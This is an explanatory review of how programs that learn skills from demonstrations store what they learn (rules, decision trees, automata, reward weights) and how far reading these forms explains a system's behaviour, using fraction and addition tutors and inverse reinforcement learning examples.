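# Inspectable skills learned from demonstrations, and how far they explain what a system has learned

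## Explicit skills and why they may be easier to understand

Some computer programs learn a task from a person who shows them how to do a step, then marks their attempts at the next problem right or wrong. A few of these programs turn the lessons into explicit skills, which are rules that a person can read. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1980s, mostly with school arithmetic and algebra, both to build teaching software and to model how children learn. The programs also offer a small, clean setting for studying how much better people understand a machine-learning system when they can read what it has learned.

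*Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a skill, called AddNum, that applies to sums such as 1/5 + 2/5. In English, it could be written as "if the sign is a plus and the denominators are equal, add the numerators and write the result in the numerator box of the answer." Its conditions include the test `Equals(Arg0.below.value, Arg1.below.value)`, where Arg0 and Arg1 stand for the two numerators. Anyone who knows that `below.value` means "the number in the box underneath" can see that the program checks for equal denominators before it adds.

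The same researchers gave the same exercises to a neural network, which learned through trial, error and reward to assign a value to each possible action. The network receives the problem as a list of 2,000 zeros and ones and chooses from 2,702 actions: writing any number from 1 to 450 in any of six boxes, marking a checkbox, or pressing the "done" button. Given 1/5 + 2/5, a well-trained network assigns the highest value to writing 3 in the answer's numerator, but its output doesn't show whether it added anything or compared the denominators. An earlier paper, also titled *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues, 2021), used a network with three hidden layers of 800 units for this task. The connections between those layers alone have 1.28 million weights, and whatever the network has learned about fractions is spread across them.

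In the 2025 experiment, both kinds of learner got their average error on fractions below 10%, but the network needed 11,315 problems, even with a worked step after each mistake, and the rule learner needed 20. This gap in speed is separate from readability. A decision tree, which stores what it learns as a branching series of tests, needed 1,944 problems when choosing from the same list of actions. Weitekamp and colleagues attribute most of the rule learner's advantage to the way it divides learning among several cooperating mechanisms. In *Learning Expert Models for Educationally Relevant Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, MacLellan and Gupta (2021) trained a different kind of network learner to mastery in both fractions and long addition, though it needed thousands of times more examples than a rule learner.

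### The basic terms

A demonstration is a recorded example of someone correctly doing a step or a whole task. In teaching software, it consists of the state of the screen, the box the person acted on, and what they put there.

A policy is a mapping from situations to actions. Researchers write it π(s) → a, with s for the situation and a for the action. The definition leaves open what form the mapping takes, so the network's weights hold a policy and a set of rules is a policy too. The policy of a rule learner has visible joints, which Weitekamp and colleagues wrote in 2021 as

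When(s, Where(s)) → How(Where(s)) = a.

Where(s) picks out the boxes a skill could read from and write to, How computes the value to write, and When determines whether the skill should act on those boxes.

In this line of work, a skill is a reusable production rule, with a set of conditions on the left-hand side and an action on the right. If the conditions hold, the program may take the action. Several skills can match the same screen, and one skill can match it in several places, so the program may have to choose among several candidate actions. Reading one rule is therefore not enough to know what the program will do next.

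A simulated learner is a program that learns a task from the same lessons a student gets, so that researchers can compare the two. The lessons usually come from an intelligent tutoring system, teaching software that checks each step of a student's solution and gives hints. Some researchers now also use "simulated learner" for large language models that produce student-like answers. Weitekamp and colleagues object that such models generate responses without learning from the lesson. *SMTB* (2026), which presents pattern-matching software for simulated learners, makes the same distinction.

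"Apprenticeship learning" is a broader term, and readers who know it from robotics may expect something else. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how an expert trades one aim against another. They assumed that the expert is maximising a reward, a score made of weighted features, and tried to recover that reward from the expert's behaviour. MacLellan (2016), in *Apprentice Learner Architecture*, used the term for the way people learn a new subject from an expert's demonstrations and feedback, and his programs learn rules. Both uses involve learning a task from an expert's demonstrations, but Abbeel and Ng's method produces a set of aims to inspect, while MacLellan's produces a procedure. A short list of weighted aims may be as readable as a rule and still be a wrong account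 of what the expert wanted, since Abbeel and Ng showed that their program can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's true reward.

### What it means to understand a model

AddNum is obviously easier to read than a million weights, but it is less clear what a person gains from reading it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished three meanings of "transparent".

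A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton noted that this can refer to the size of the model or to the computation needed for one prediction. The two can differ in a decision tree, which may have a huge number of nodes even though any one prediction follows a short path from root to leaf.

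A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into plain words. For example, a tree node might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Even then, a part can mislead when read alone. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

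Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks, and added that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses. Lipton classed the reasons people give for their actions as post-hoc explanations, which can be informative without showing how a decision was made.

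The meaning of the third term, algorithmic transparency, has drifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's names but uses this one to mean that the mathematical route from input to output can be inspected. Under that definition, none of the three terms covers training, so Lipton's definition is more useful for programs that learn.

Lipton denied that rule systems, decision trees or linear models are inherently interpretable, and thought an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. AddNum does well on decomposability, because "the number below this one" already means something to the reader. Whether the whole program is simulatable depends on how many other skills it contains and how they compete. It also depends on the reader, because, as Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024) point out in *AI2T*, checking a learned program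 by eye takes some programming skill and familiarity with its notation.

### Three questions to ask of a learned skill

Someone who inspects a learned skill may want to know what the system will do, what procedure it will follow, or why it learned that procedure. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one may not answer the others.

Suppose a program has learned to add fractions with equal denominators, and has a skill for filling in the denominator of the answer. The skill might copy the left denominator or the right one. If it acts only when the two are equal, both versions give the same answer on every problem, so testing can't distinguish them, but a person can by reading the rule. If the program copies the left one, the rule doesn't show why. Perhaps the teacher pointed to the left box during the demonstration, or perhaps the program's search happened to try that box first.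 To find out, one needs the demonstrations, the order of the search and a list of what the program could do before training.

Either version works here, but the last question matters when conditions change. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. Suppose a doctor can see from the model that asthma lowers the predicted risk. The doctor would then know the model's procedure, but the reason for it lies in how hospitals treated the patients in the data. If a hospital used the model for triage, patients with asthma would get less of the care that had been keeping them alive.

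Testing alone can largely answer the first question, at least for problems like those in the test. Reading helps most with the second. A readable rule helps with the third by giving a person something definite to ask about, but the answer has to come from the training.

### Two tutoring tasks

Several of the main experiments use the same two exercises, fraction arithmetic and multi-column addition.

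The fraction tutor sets three kinds of problems. If the fractions are to be added and their denominators are equal, the student adds the numerators and keeps the denominator. If the denominators differ, the student first marks a box labelled "I need to convert these fractions before solving", then converts both fractions and adds them. If the fractions are to be multiplied, the student multiplies the numerators and the denominators without converting them. To convert fractions, the student multiplies the two denominators to get a common denominator, then multiplies each numerator by the other fraction's denominator. For example, 4/10 + 4/9 becomes 36/90 + 40/90 = 76/90. The student may fill in the four conversion boxes in any order and the two answer boxes in either order, then presses "done".

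The arithmetic here is easy, but choosing the right procedure is harder, because all three share one screen and only the operator and the denominators show which one applies. A program that has practised only on equal denominators has had no need to learn the test in AddNum, and its skill may look perfect until the first problem with unequal ones.

The addition tutor teaches the standard method for adding large numbers, usually with three digits each. In 539 + 421, the right-hand column adds up to 10, so the student writes 0 and carries a 1. The middle column is then 1 + 3 + 2, which gives 6, and the left-hand column gives 9. The steps vary with the digits because the student carries only when a column reaches ten, and then has to add three numbers in the next column instead of two. The same skill should work in every column, so the program has to describe a box by its position relative to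 other boxes rather than by its name.

In the addition example, the total 10 never appears on the screen. An observer sees only the 0 and can't tell from it how it was produced, whereas a learned rule that takes the ones digit of a sum makes the hidden step explicit.

For both exercises, researchers can write down every correct next step at every point in a problem. They can therefore check a learned skill against the full correct procedure, which is possible for few real tasks.

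### From Sierra to AI2T

These systems grew out of research on children's mistakes. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* traces the work to a 1978 study by Brown and Burton, who found that students of subtraction had a surprising variety of "bugs", small misconceptions that repeatedly cause the same error. In *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, VanLehn (1985) argued that students learn arithmetic from examples, not, as was commonly thought, by understanding the teacher's explanation. His program Sierra learned subtraction from examples, and it reproduced and explained more of the mistakes in student data than earlier case-by-case analyses had. SimStudent had a more practical purpose. *Teaching the Teacher* (Matsuda, Cohen and Koedinger, 2014) describes how people without much programming experience could build a tutoring system by teaching the program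 to solve the problems. In *The Apprentice Learner Architecture*, MacLellan, Harpstead and colleagues (2016) used their system to test theories of learning against student data. MacLellan (2017) reported in *Computational Models of Human Learning* that two versions of it, each starting from six operators and three types of relational knowledge, reached human-level performance in seven further tutors across language, mathematics, engineering and science. AI2T, from 2024, is again a tool for building tutoring systems, and authors train it in 20 to 30 minutes. Like Sierra, it arranges skills into a hierarchical task network, which breaks a task into subtasks and finally into single skills, but it does not need Sierra's carefully ordered lessons. The newest work, *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp, 2026), compares the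 expressions before and after a worked step to decide which explanations of the step a learner should try first.

Together, these systems have learned dozens of subjects, from algebra and stoichiometry to choosing between English articles, and nearly all of them are tasks that people can write out as rules. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) says that SimStudent and the Apprentice Learner are interpretable but need a lot of hand-built structure and scale poorly to open-ended domains. That structure also accounts for much of their readability. The rule AddNum is easy to read in good part because people chose its terms before the first lesson, including the boxes on the screen, the relation "below" and the function that adds two numbers.

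## Choosing the form of what is learned

Before a program can learn from demonstrations, its designers have to decide what it will store. Researchers have built programs that learn sets of rules like AddNum, decision trees, automata (diagrams of the stages of a task) or lists of weighted aims. All of these are easier to read than a network's weights, but a reader learns different things from each, and each leaves a different part of the system hidden.

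### Rules and short programs

A reader can look up what a single skill in a rule set does, but not always which skill the program will choose when several match. Using rules did not obviously reduce accuracy on the fraction exercises, but people had to supply the operations and relations that the program used to build the rules.

This is harder for robots, since camera images and joint angles don't come with ready-made terms like "denominator". Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *From explanation to synthesis*, worked with a robot that had to move its arm to four coloured blocks and a toy duck in a fixed order, then reverse the order on reaching the duck. They assumed that any such task is a chain of simple controllers, each of which moves the joints towards a set of target angles. Their method uses one demonstration to estimate when the controller changes, groups similar targets together,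 and turns the resulting sequence into a program with loops and conditionals. An operator can project each target onto the camera image and check that it lies on the right block. The method described the task with five controllers, while an alternative that fits linear equations to the motion needed 15 equations, because it may use several for one target.

The readable program still depends on neural networks. Burke and colleagues trained one network on 1,700 pairs of images and arm velocities to suggest where the targets might be. They trained others to find the targets in new images. If the robot reaches for the wrong place, the fault may be in one of these networks, and the operator could read the whole program without finding it.

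### Decision trees

In a decision tree, only one path of tests fits each input, so the reader can follow it to an action without choosing between competing rules.

Trees work poorly when the demonstrators disagree. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2020) give the example of drivers who overtake a slow car, some on the left and others on the right. A program that averages the two will drive into the car ahead. They were mainly interested in scheduling in factories and hospitals, where experienced staff have their own rules of thumb.

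Their solution, the Personalized Neural Tree, is a neural network in the shape of a decision tree. An ordinary test such as "is the wait longer than ten minutes?" jumps from no to yes, which makes it hard to improve by the small adjustments that train a network. The neural tree replaces it with a soft test:

y = σ[α ψ · (β ∘ x − φ)]

Here x is a list of numbers that describe the situation and the person. The program multiplies each number by its weight in β and subtracts its threshold in φ. The list ψ determines how much each comparison counts. The function σ turns the total into y, the probability of taking the "true" branch, and α controls how sharply y changes with the total. Each leaf of the tree holds a probability for every action, and the program averages these probabilities across the leaves, weighting each leaf by the probability of reaching it.

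The numbers that describe a person are called an embedding. Everyone starts with the same embedding, and training adjusts each person's embedding, together with the tree, to predict that person's choices. A second network estimates the embedding from the situation and the predicted action. Training also reduces this network's error, which pushes the tree to use the embedding. For a new person, the program starts from the average embedding and adjusts it after each observed choice, without changing the tree.

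After training, Paleja and colleagues convert the network to a Boolean tree, which uses yes-or-no tests. They keep only the comparison with the largest value in ψ at each node, making its threshold sharp, and only the most probable action at each leaf. The network has the structure of a tree from the start, so this differs from fitting a separate tree to a trained network's outputs. The table gives the share of the demonstrators' choices that each version predicted correctly.

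| Task | Before conversion | After conversion | Ordinary decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem with two hidden strategies | 97.30% | 96.13% | 55.76% |
| Simulated scheduling of 20 tasks | 96.13% | 99.66% | 32.4% |
| Taxi driver's decisions | 88.22% | 77.73% | 74.90% |

The paper also gives 95.30% for the first figure, so it is unclear whether conversion made the toy problem result slightly worse or slightly better. Conversion improved the scheduling result but lowered the taxi result by more than ten points. The taxi task was the only one based on human strategies, and the drop is surprising because the 70 strategies people supplied were decision trees, although a single tree had to cover all of them. An ordinary tree that received the learned embeddings as extra inputs did much better on the taxi task, at 87.85%, but got only 53.66% and 32.85% on the other two.

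The embedding is also the hardest part of the converted tree to read. In the toy problem, the input x is 0 or 1 and z is any number. One kind of demonstrator answers x when z is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and the other kind does the reverse. Whenever x is 1, the two give opposite answers, so a tree can't predict both without a test on the embedding. That test might be whether the embedding's second number is above 0.4, but a reader can't tell from the tree what that number stands for. The converted tree doesn't compute the embedding either, so Paleja and colleagues run the original network beforehand or alongside the tree to get it.

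Following a tree by hand can also take longer than its size suggests. One version of the method predicts whether a person would prefer one action to another, then adds up the results over all pairs. With 20 candidate actions, a reader has to go through the tree 380 times to make one prediction. Even so, participants in a small user study worked out the output of a tree more accurately than that of a neural network.

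### Automata

In some tasks, what to do next depends on what has already happened. A person packing a lunchbox does different things before and after picking up the sandwich, even when standing in the same place. A finite-state automaton represents such a task as a set of stages and a list of the events that lead from one stage to another.

Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations*, taught a program to pack a lunchbox in a simulated grid. In the automaton it learned, picking up the sandwich or the burger leads from stage S0 to S1, and putting it in the lunchbox leads to S2. Picking up the banana leads to S3, and putting it in the lunchbox leads to the goal. Hitting an obstacle leads to a "trap" stage with no way out.

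An earlier version of the method needed a label for the current stage at every moment of each demonstration, so the user almost had to know the automaton already. The 2020 version infers the stages. It turns each demonstration into a string of events and tabulates how often each beginning of a string is followed by each ending. The program makes a first estimate of the number of stages from the table's rank, which measures how many independent patterns the table contains, and factors the table to get a first guess at the transitions. It then adjusts the transitions and rewards until a planner that uses them reproduces the demonstrations.

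The planner works out how good it is to be in each square s at each stage f. It considers every possible move, takes the best, and then updates the value with

V(s, f) = Σ TM(f′ | f, M(s)) · V̂(s, f′),

where the sum runs over all stages f′. M(s) is the event that occurs in square s, such as picking up the banana, and TM is the automaton's table of transitions. V̂ is the value of the best move before the program takes the change of stage into account. Suppose a user edits TM so that the banana leads out of stage S0 and the sandwich doesn't. The banana's square becomes more valuable at that stage, and the planner heads for it without any new training.

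Araki and colleagues compared their automaton learner with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. In new lunchbox problems, the learner completed the task correctly 99.94% of the time after 500 demonstrations, and the network 82.44% after 9,000. The learner also succeeded every time at opening a cabinet and at driving with traffic lights, while the network succeeded 89.58% and 58.60% of the time, respectively. The learner's drawback was computing time, with training taking from 1.4 hours to 7.5 days. It also had an advantage, because the researchers specified in advance which event belongs to each square, where each move leads, and that obstacles probably lead to the trap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how readability alone affects accuracy.

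The researchers expected the driving automaton to put the car in a waiting stage at a red light and release it at a green one. In the learned automaton, the car instead can't reach the goal until it has encountered a green light. The cars in the demonstrations always passed one on the way, so the demonstrations contained no evidence that the goal could be reached without it. The automaton scored perfectly on the test despite this mistake, but a reader can see the mistake in the table of transitions and predict that the car would never finish on a road without traffic lights.

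The researchers also edited automata that ran a real robot arm. With the original lunchbox and cabinet automata, the arm succeeded in all 40 trials. After three different edits to the lunchbox automaton, such as putting the banana first, the arm succeeded in 58 of 60. Making the arm fetch the key before checking the cabinet required changes at three stages, and the arm then succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. All the failures were mechanical, such as a dropped object. The edits changed the behaviour as intended, but the cabinet example suggests that the person making them has to think through the whole task.

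Araki and colleagues call a policy interpretable if an automaton defines how its high-level actions relate to each other. By that definition, a policy's format makes it interpretable, whether or not a given reader can understand it. The automaton also gives only the order of the stages. The planner computes the path between them, and in the robot trials a motion-capture system located the objects.

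### Reward weights

In the method of Abbeel and Ng, a reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a situation. The reward for being in state s is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features, such as, in a driving task, whether the car has just hit another one or is in the right lane. A reward function contains no steps or stages. To get behaviour from it, a reinforcement learning program has to search for the policy that collects the most reward.

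The method summarises a policy π by its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π]

This is the average amount of each feature that the policy collects over time, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later moments count for less. The total reward a policy can expect is then simply w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's:

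1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations. Choose any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a total length of at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for these weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

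The result is a collection of policies. A person can test them and pick one, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average close to μ_E.

Suppose the final policy π̃ has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. If the expert's true weights are w\*, the difference in performance is

|w\*·μ(π̃) − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for any w\* of length at most 1, so the proof works without identifying the true weights. The algorithm uses the weights found in step 2 only to find the next policy. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm always stops after a limited number of rounds, and that if the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, a small approximation error causes a correspondingly small loss.

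They tried the method in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The program imitated all five, and most of the weights looked sensible. For the careful style, collisions had a weight of −0.077, and the right lane, which the driver was meant to prefer, had the highest weight. For a style in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, collisions had a weight of +0.234.

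Another style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The program gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81, the left lane −0.28 and the right lane −0.51. The driver never entered the left or right lane, and the description of the style doesn't mention a preference between them, so the difference in their weights may not mean that the driver disliked the right lane almost twice as much as the left.

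### When different rewards produce the same behaviour

The weights can be far from the truth, as a small example shows. A courier at a depot can either stay there or go to a shop that can be reached only by crossing a bridge. Suppose the courier values reaching the shop at 0.9 and mildly dislikes the bridge, at −0.1. Crossing is worth 0.8 in total and staying is worth 0. Suppose instead that the courier loves the bridge, at 0.9, and mildly dislikes the shop, at −0.1. Crossing is still worth 0.8, so the courier will cross in either case. Even a courier who sometimes makes mistakes would make them equally often in both cases, if their frequency depends only on the totals.

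We can run the algorithm above by hand if we ignore γ. If the first policy is to stay at the depot, its counts for the bridge and the shop are both 0, while the courier's are both 1. The weights that favour the courier by the largest margin are about 0.71 each. The best policy for these weights is to cross, which matches the courier exactly, so the algorithm stops. It has learned the right behaviour from a reward that is wrong in both cases.

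The difference matters if someone opens a tunnel from the depot straight to the shop. The courier who wants to reach the shop will take the tunnel, worth 0.9, while the one who loves the bridge will keep crossing it. A program with the learned weights will always choose the bridge.

Researchers have known of this ambiguity from the beginning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Call the demonstrated action in each state a₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

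(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. R lists the reward for each state, P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states after action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that replacing the demonstrated action with another one, for a single step, never improves the expected future. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, since every action is then equally good. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore added further criteria for choosing among the rewards that pass.

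More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, they produce the same distribution of data, so no statistical method can distinguish them from that data alone. One way to construct such rewards is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. In the courier example, adding 1 for stepping onto the bridge and subtracting 1 for stepping off turns the first reward into the second. This works because everyone who reaches the shop has just left the bridge, which stops being true when the tunnel opens. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves, for a standard model of a slightly random expert, that demonstrations in one environment leave exactly two kinds of uncertainty about the reward: potential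 shaping, and changes to the reward in situations the expert never reaches.

How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for two common models of a slightly random expert, all the rewards that fit rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. If the effects of actions change, even in one state, a reward that fits is no longer guaranteed to have the right optimal policy. This is a worst-case result, so a learned reward may still transfer well. It also assumes that the model of the expert is correct, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic for people.

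Abbeel and Ng chose to learn rewards partly because their field regarded a reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A recent experiment shows that a learned reward can transfer poorly when all the demonstrations come from one environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated small random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured its largest loss in performance across 1,000 new environments. With one type of training set, a reward learned in a single environment led to a loss of 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.15 from directly copying the expert's actions in that environment.

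The remedy is to watch the expert in different environments. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that the reward can be recovered from demonstrations in two environments if these differ enough, or from experts who discount the future at two different rates. Villin and colleagues let the program choose the environment that would reveal most about the reward, and the loss fell to 0.03. In a test with mazes, the program often chose mazes with no solution. With every goal blocked, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that no square within reach was better than another. For the courier, one demonstration with the tunnel open would probably be enough. But if none of the available environments tests some part of the reward, that part stays unknown however many demonstrations the expert gives. The method has also been tried only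 on small problems, with features the researchers chose in advance.

Of the four forms, only a list of weights seems to explain why the expert acts. The table below compares all four on the three questions from the first section.

| Form | What will the system do? | What procedure will it follow? | Why did it learn that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | The reader has to find every skill that matches and know how the program chooses among them. | Each rule gives its conditions and its operation. | The answer lies in the demonstrations, the order of the search and the operations available before training. |
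| Decision tree | One path leads to an answer, once the reader knows the person's embedding. | The tree gives the tests and their order, but not the meaning of the embedding. | The answer lies in the demonstrations and in the network that produced the embedding. |
| Automaton | The reader can predict the order of the stages, but needs the planner for individual moves. | The transitions show which events move the task forward. | An odd transition, like the one for the green light, tells the reader what to look for in the demonstrations. |
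| Reward weights | Someone has to solve the planning problem for each new environment. | The weights contain no procedure. | The weights suggest what the expert wanted, but other weights may fit equally well. |

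## Choosing what the learner sees and knows beforehand

All four forms build on terms that someone chose before training. The lunchbox automaton needed events such as picking up the banana, and the driving rewards needed features such as being in the right lane. A rule is only as readable as its terms, such as `below`, `value` and `Equals` in AddNum.

### What the program receives

At every step, the Apprentice Learner receives a list of the boxes and buttons in the tutor, with labelled facts about each, rather than a picture of the screen. Weitekamp and colleagues printed part of such a list in 2021. It includes inpA1, a text field that holds the digit 9, with inpB1 below it, inpA2 to its left and nothing to its right. The list also gives inpA1's size and position and marks it as not editable, which means it either is part of the problem or already holds a correct answer.

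The terms in AddNum come from facts like these. To evaluate `Arg0.below.value`, the program starts at the box Arg0, follows the link to the box below, and reads the value there. The word "denominator" appears nowhere, so if a tutor wrote fractions on one line, with the denominator to the right of a slash, the same test would not find the denominator.

For this format, Weitekamp and colleagues assume that the program can already recognise letters and digits, notice whether feedback is positive or negative, and tell which boxes are next to or inside each other, because the students they want to model can do these things too. They don't assume that it knows the subject, so in algebra, for example, the program gets the raw text of an expression and has to learn how the expression divides into parts.

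The program also starts with primitive functions, which are operations it can combine to reproduce a demonstrated value. Sometimes it is also given features, which are tests it can use in a rule's conditions. The table lists what Weitekamp and colleagues supplied in the 2025 experiment.

| | Fraction arithmetic | Multi-column addition |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Every box or button, with its identifier, type, position, shape and value | The same |
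| Primitive functions | `Add(a,b)`, `Multiply(a,b)` | `Add(a,b)`, `Add3(a,b,c)`, `OnesDigit(a)`, `TensDigit(a)` |
| Features | `Equals(a,b)` | None |
| Extra help with demonstrations | None | The boxes whose values the teacher used |

The last row is there because a single digit is easy to produce by accident, and the program often found irrelevant ways to get the right one. The feature `Equals` does no arithmetic, but the program needs it to learn to check for equal denominators.

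### When a function is missing

Suppose the program has `Add` but not `Multiply`. The teacher starts converting 4/10 + 4/9 by writing 90 as a common denominator, and the program searches for a combination of its functions that turns the numbers on the screen into 90. The search usually stops after at most three rounds of combining functions. In three rounds, the largest number the program can reach is 80, by repeatedly doubling 10, so it finds nothing. It still creates a new skill, but stores 90 as a constant, so the skill's action is to write 90.

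A reader can spot a skill that writes a fixed value because its action doesn't refer to any other box. For example, AddNum's action uses the values of Arg0 and Arg1, while "write 90" uses no values. If the program also has separate skills that write 143 and 56, it is probably memorising answers, and the designer should look for a missing function. In the fraction experiment, all of the neural network's actions wrote fixed values.

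A constant can be correct. The skill that marks the conversion box has to store "x" as a constant, because none of the functions for fractions can produce it. The carried 1 in long addition is a less obvious case. When a student adds two numbers, no column comes to more than 19, so "write 1" is right for every carry. With three numbers, a column can come to 27, and the student has to carry a 2. A reader who finds "write 1" in a rule therefore has to know which problems the rule is for to judge whether it is correct.

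A missing function may also leave no constant in the program. If the denominators are 2 and 3, a program without `Multiply` can produce 6 by adding 3 to itself. The rule refers to a box and looks normal, but anyone who knows how to convert fractions can see that it is wrong.

### Names and meanings

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised his colleagues for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND hasn't shown that it understands anything. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

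The same test works on a learned rule. If someone renamed `Equals` to G0034 throughout the program, AddNum would behave as before, but a reader would have to read G0034's code or try it on pairs of numbers to find out what it does. This takes a minute for `Equals`, and the name turns out to fit, but readers have to take more on trust from the name when a function does more.

The boxes in a tutor hold text, so when AI2T learns to multiply two numbers, the full formula is `string(float(A.value) * float(B.value))`. It converts two pieces of text to numbers, multiplies them, and converts the result back to text. Weitekamp and colleagues hide these conversions from the person teaching AI2T, who sees only 2 * 3, with each number in the same colour as the border of its box. This makes it much easier to pick the right formula from a list. But if the last conversion produced "6.0" where the tutor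 required "6", the tutor might reject the answer even though the displayed formula looked right.

The teacher can also supply the names. SimStudent receives a label, such as "divide", with every demonstration and usually learns one rule per label. *Integrating representation learning and skill learning in a human-like intelligent agent* (Li, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) shows SimStudent using its "divide" skill to divide both sides of an equation by 3 when it should have divided by −3. The label correctly names the operation but doesn't show that the divisor is wrong.

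### Vocabularies that programs learn

A learner could make this mistake by treating a coefficient as the number in front of a letter. That works for 5x but fails for −5x, where the coefficient includes the minus sign; for −x, where it is −1; and for 3(x+2), where no letter directly follows the 3. Li and colleagues call "coefficient" a deep feature, one that experts see and beginners don't.

In the original SimStudent, programmers wrote a function that extracts the coefficient. A correct rule for −3x = 6 can then be very short: if the left-hand side has no constant term, get its coefficient and write "divide" followed by that number. The rule is easy to read partly because the function hides most of the difficulty.

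Li and colleagues built a version of SimStudent that learns such features for itself. It uses grammar induction, which looks for recurring pieces in a set of expressions and works out how they fit together. For instance, it might learn to split −3x into a signed number and a variable without anyone labelling the parts. Starting with only general abilities, such as adding numbers and copying text, the new version did much better than the original with the same abilities. It learned nearly as well as the original did with hand-written algebra functions. In the paper, Li and colleagues report results only for algebra, though they mention similar results elsewhere.

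A learned feature saves programming but makes more work for the reader. The pieces that a grammar finds are defined by the strings they cover and have labels like G0034, so the reader has to look at those strings before calling a piece a "coefficient".

Lawley and MacLellan (2023), in *VAL*, used a language model to choose names. VAL, the Verbal Apprentice Learner, learns tasks through typed conversation. In a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, it started with two primitive actions: `moveTo`, which finds a path to an object and walks there, and `pressSpace`, which presses the space bar. When a user tells VAL to get an onion, it prompts the user for the steps. If the user replies that it should go to the onion and press space, VAL defines a new action, `get`, as `moveTo` followed by `pressSpace`. It can then use `get` in larger tasks such as cooking.

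The language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, splits the user's instructions into steps, matches them to known actions and picks the objects. It also names each new action and determines which objects become variables, so that a lesson about onions also works for tomatoes. Users can read and run the finished definitions without the language model.

Lawley and MacLellan asked 12 experienced programmers to teach VAL to make onion soup, and nine fully succeeded. Participants approved 93% of the model's splits into steps, 88% of its choices of objects, and 81% of its choices of variables. For matching steps to known actions, approval was 82% with GPT-3.5 and 97% with GPT-4. The model sometimes left an object fixed when it should have been a variable, so a constant in one of VAL's definitions may be a parsing error rather than a sign of a missing primitive.

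The researchers didn't measure the quality of the names, because participants had no chance to approve or reject them. They note that users generally found the display of learned actions easy to understand. This suggests the names were clear, but a clear name can still be misleading. A user could teach VAL to put an onion in the pot by telling it to go to the pot and hit space. Apart from the object, this definition would be the same as the one for `get`, because the effect of the space bar depends on what the character is holding and facing. VAL also doesn't learn preconditions, so nothing in the definition of `get` requires empty hands.

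Robots need terms that apply to camera images. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gets them from a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in text. The terms are predicates, statements about objects that can be true or false, such as `NoObjectsOnTop(table)`. Given images from a few human demonstrations, the model suggests predicates that might matter, often more than 100, and judges which are true in each image. A search adds predicates one at a time, keeping those that best help a planner solve the demonstrated tasks. The system also learns what must be true before each of the robot's skills can be used and what the skill changes. For a new goal, the model judges the selected predicates from the robot's camera images, and the planner finds a sequence of skills.

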